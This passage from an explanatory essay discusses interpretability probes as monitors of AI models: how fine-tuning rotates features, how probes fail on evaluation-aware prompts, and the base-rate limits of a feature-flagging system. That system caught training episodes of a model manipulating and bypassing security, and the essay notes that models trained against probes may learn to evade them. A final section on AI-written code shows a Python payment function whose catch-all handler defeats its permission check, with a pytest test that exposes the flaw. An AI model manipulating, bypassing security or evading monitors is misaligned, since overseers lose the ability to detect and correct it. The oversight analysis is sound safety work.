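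The main argument against relying on correlation is that further training can move or weaken an unused feature without visibly changing what the model does. If the model's behaviour depends on a feature, training that preserves the behaviour is more likely to preserve the feature too. The evidence on how often unused features change is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that their harmfulness reading survived fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that the first stage of fine-tuning turned the directions for moral content by about 40 degrees, and that preference training and reinforcement learning then hardly moved them. A newly trained probe could still read the moral content perfectly.

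A rotation of that size would make a probe that nobody had updated miss more harmful requests. Suppose harmful requests score 3 on average and harmless ones 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. An alarm that goes off above 1.5 misses about 7% of harmful requests. If the feature turns by 40 degrees and everything else stays the same, the old probe picks up only about 76% of the difference between the two averages. Harmful requests now average 2.3, and the alarm misses 22% of them. The rate of false alarms stays at 7%, so an overseer who monitored only false alarms would not notice the change.

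A probe's reading can also stop matching the model's behaviour on new inputs. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports results on prompts rewritten to make it harder for models to tell tests from real use. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy at this task fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. The probe still detected test-like prompts very well, but it had become a misleading guide to what Gemma would answer.

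The two sides of this dispute partly have different alarms in mind. An alarm meant to recognise a kind of request needs only a stable correlation with such requests, which the overseer can check by testing the probe regularly on new examples. If the alarm is meant to predict what the model will do, the overseer needs evidence that the probe's reading and the model's behaviour change together, and has to collect it again whenever the model changes. In either case, a quiet alarm is weaker evidence than one that goes off, because the probe may no longer detect the feature.

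Developers already use internal readings in this way. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, describes an automated system that flags training transcripts in which a feature's activity reaches the 99th percentile. The system found episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. In one, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. These examples show that the system can work, but not how many episodes it misses or how many of its flags are false alarms.

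A 99th-percentile cutoff flags the top 1% of transcripts whether or not anything went wrong in them, so it doesn't determine either error rate. Suppose that 100 out of a million transcripts contain serious misconduct, and that the system catches 90 of them. It flags 10,000 transcripts in all, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The flags would still help investigators a great deal, because reading 10,000 transcripts at random would turn up only about one case. But they would be far too inaccurate for a system that automatically blocked every flagged action, since more than 99% of its blocks would be mistaken.

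Investigators can confirm a probe's flag by reading the transcript, so they don't need to know why the feature became active. Developers should be more careful about using a probe as a training target, since a model may learn to avoid triggering it while keeping the behaviour.

### "The code checks permission, so the action is protected"

A reviewer of AI-written code faces a similar question when a program appears to check whether an action is allowed. The earlier `delete_file` function computed the answer and never acted on it. A harder case is code that does act on the answer and still fails to protect anything:

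```python
def send_payment(user, payee, amount):
    try:
        if not may_pay(user, amount):
            raise PermissionError(user)
        bank.transfer(payee, amount)
    except Exception as e:
        log.warning("retrying: %s", e)
        bank.transfer(payee, amount)
```

A reviewer would see code that checks for permission and raises an error if the user lacks it, and static analysis would find no unused value. But the last three lines, which are supposed to retry a transfer after a network fault, catch every kind of error. When `may_pay` returns False, the program raises the permission error, catches it, logs a warning and sends the money. This mistake is plausible in AI-written code, since catching errors too broadly was the most common issue that Liu and colleagues found in AI-authored commits.

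The test that exposed `delete_file`, forcing the check to fail, works here too. If the function is in a file called `pay.py`, a programmer could write:

```python
import pay

def test_denied(monkeypatch):
    sent = []
    monkeypatch.setattr(pay, "may_pay", lambda *a: False)
    monkeypatch.setattr(pay.bank, "transfer", lambda *a: sent.append(a))
    try:
        pay.send_payment("ana", "shop", 50)
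    except PermissionError:
        pass
    assert sent == []
```

The tool `monkeypatch` temporarily replaces parts of the program. Here it makes `may_pay` always return False and replaces the real transfer with one that only records the request, so no money moves. The last line checks that the list of recorded transfers is empty. With the function above, the list contains one payment to the shop, so the test fails. Moving the permission check before the `try` fixes the problem because nothing then catches the error, and the test passes.

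The programmer should also run the test with `may_pay` returning True and confirm that exactly one transfer appears. Without this check, an empty list might only mean that the function never pays anyone. A third version of the test could make `may_pay` crash, as it might if the permissions database were unavailable. In the original function, a crash would also lead to a payment.

Replacing the answer that `may_pay` returns is the same kind of experiment as intervening on a hidden state, but it takes far less work. The programmer knows exactly where the answer is, and replacing it changes nothing else. The test takes a fraction of a second and gives the same result each time. Feng and colleagues had to locate thousands of neurons and collect 1,320 responses for each version of their edit, and they could still only set an upper limit on the effect of unspoken recognition.

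The result is also more conclusive. If the payment goes through after the check has failed, the check doesn't protect that payment, whether or not the program holds a second copy of the permission. If the payment is blocked, the test proves less, because another part of the program might call `bank.transfer` without any check. But a programmer can search the code for every call to it, or move the check inside `transfer` so that every call has to pass it. By contrast, nobody can yet list all the routes by which a feature might affect a large network's behaviour.

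Forcing the check to fail doesn't show whether `may_pay` makes the right decisions, which needs separate tests with real users and amounts. An overseer has to separate the same two questions when a probe guards a model. Measuring how often the probe is right takes many examples, because that depends on the network. The overseer can force the alarm to go off in a single run to see whether it stops the model's response, since that depends on ordinary code.
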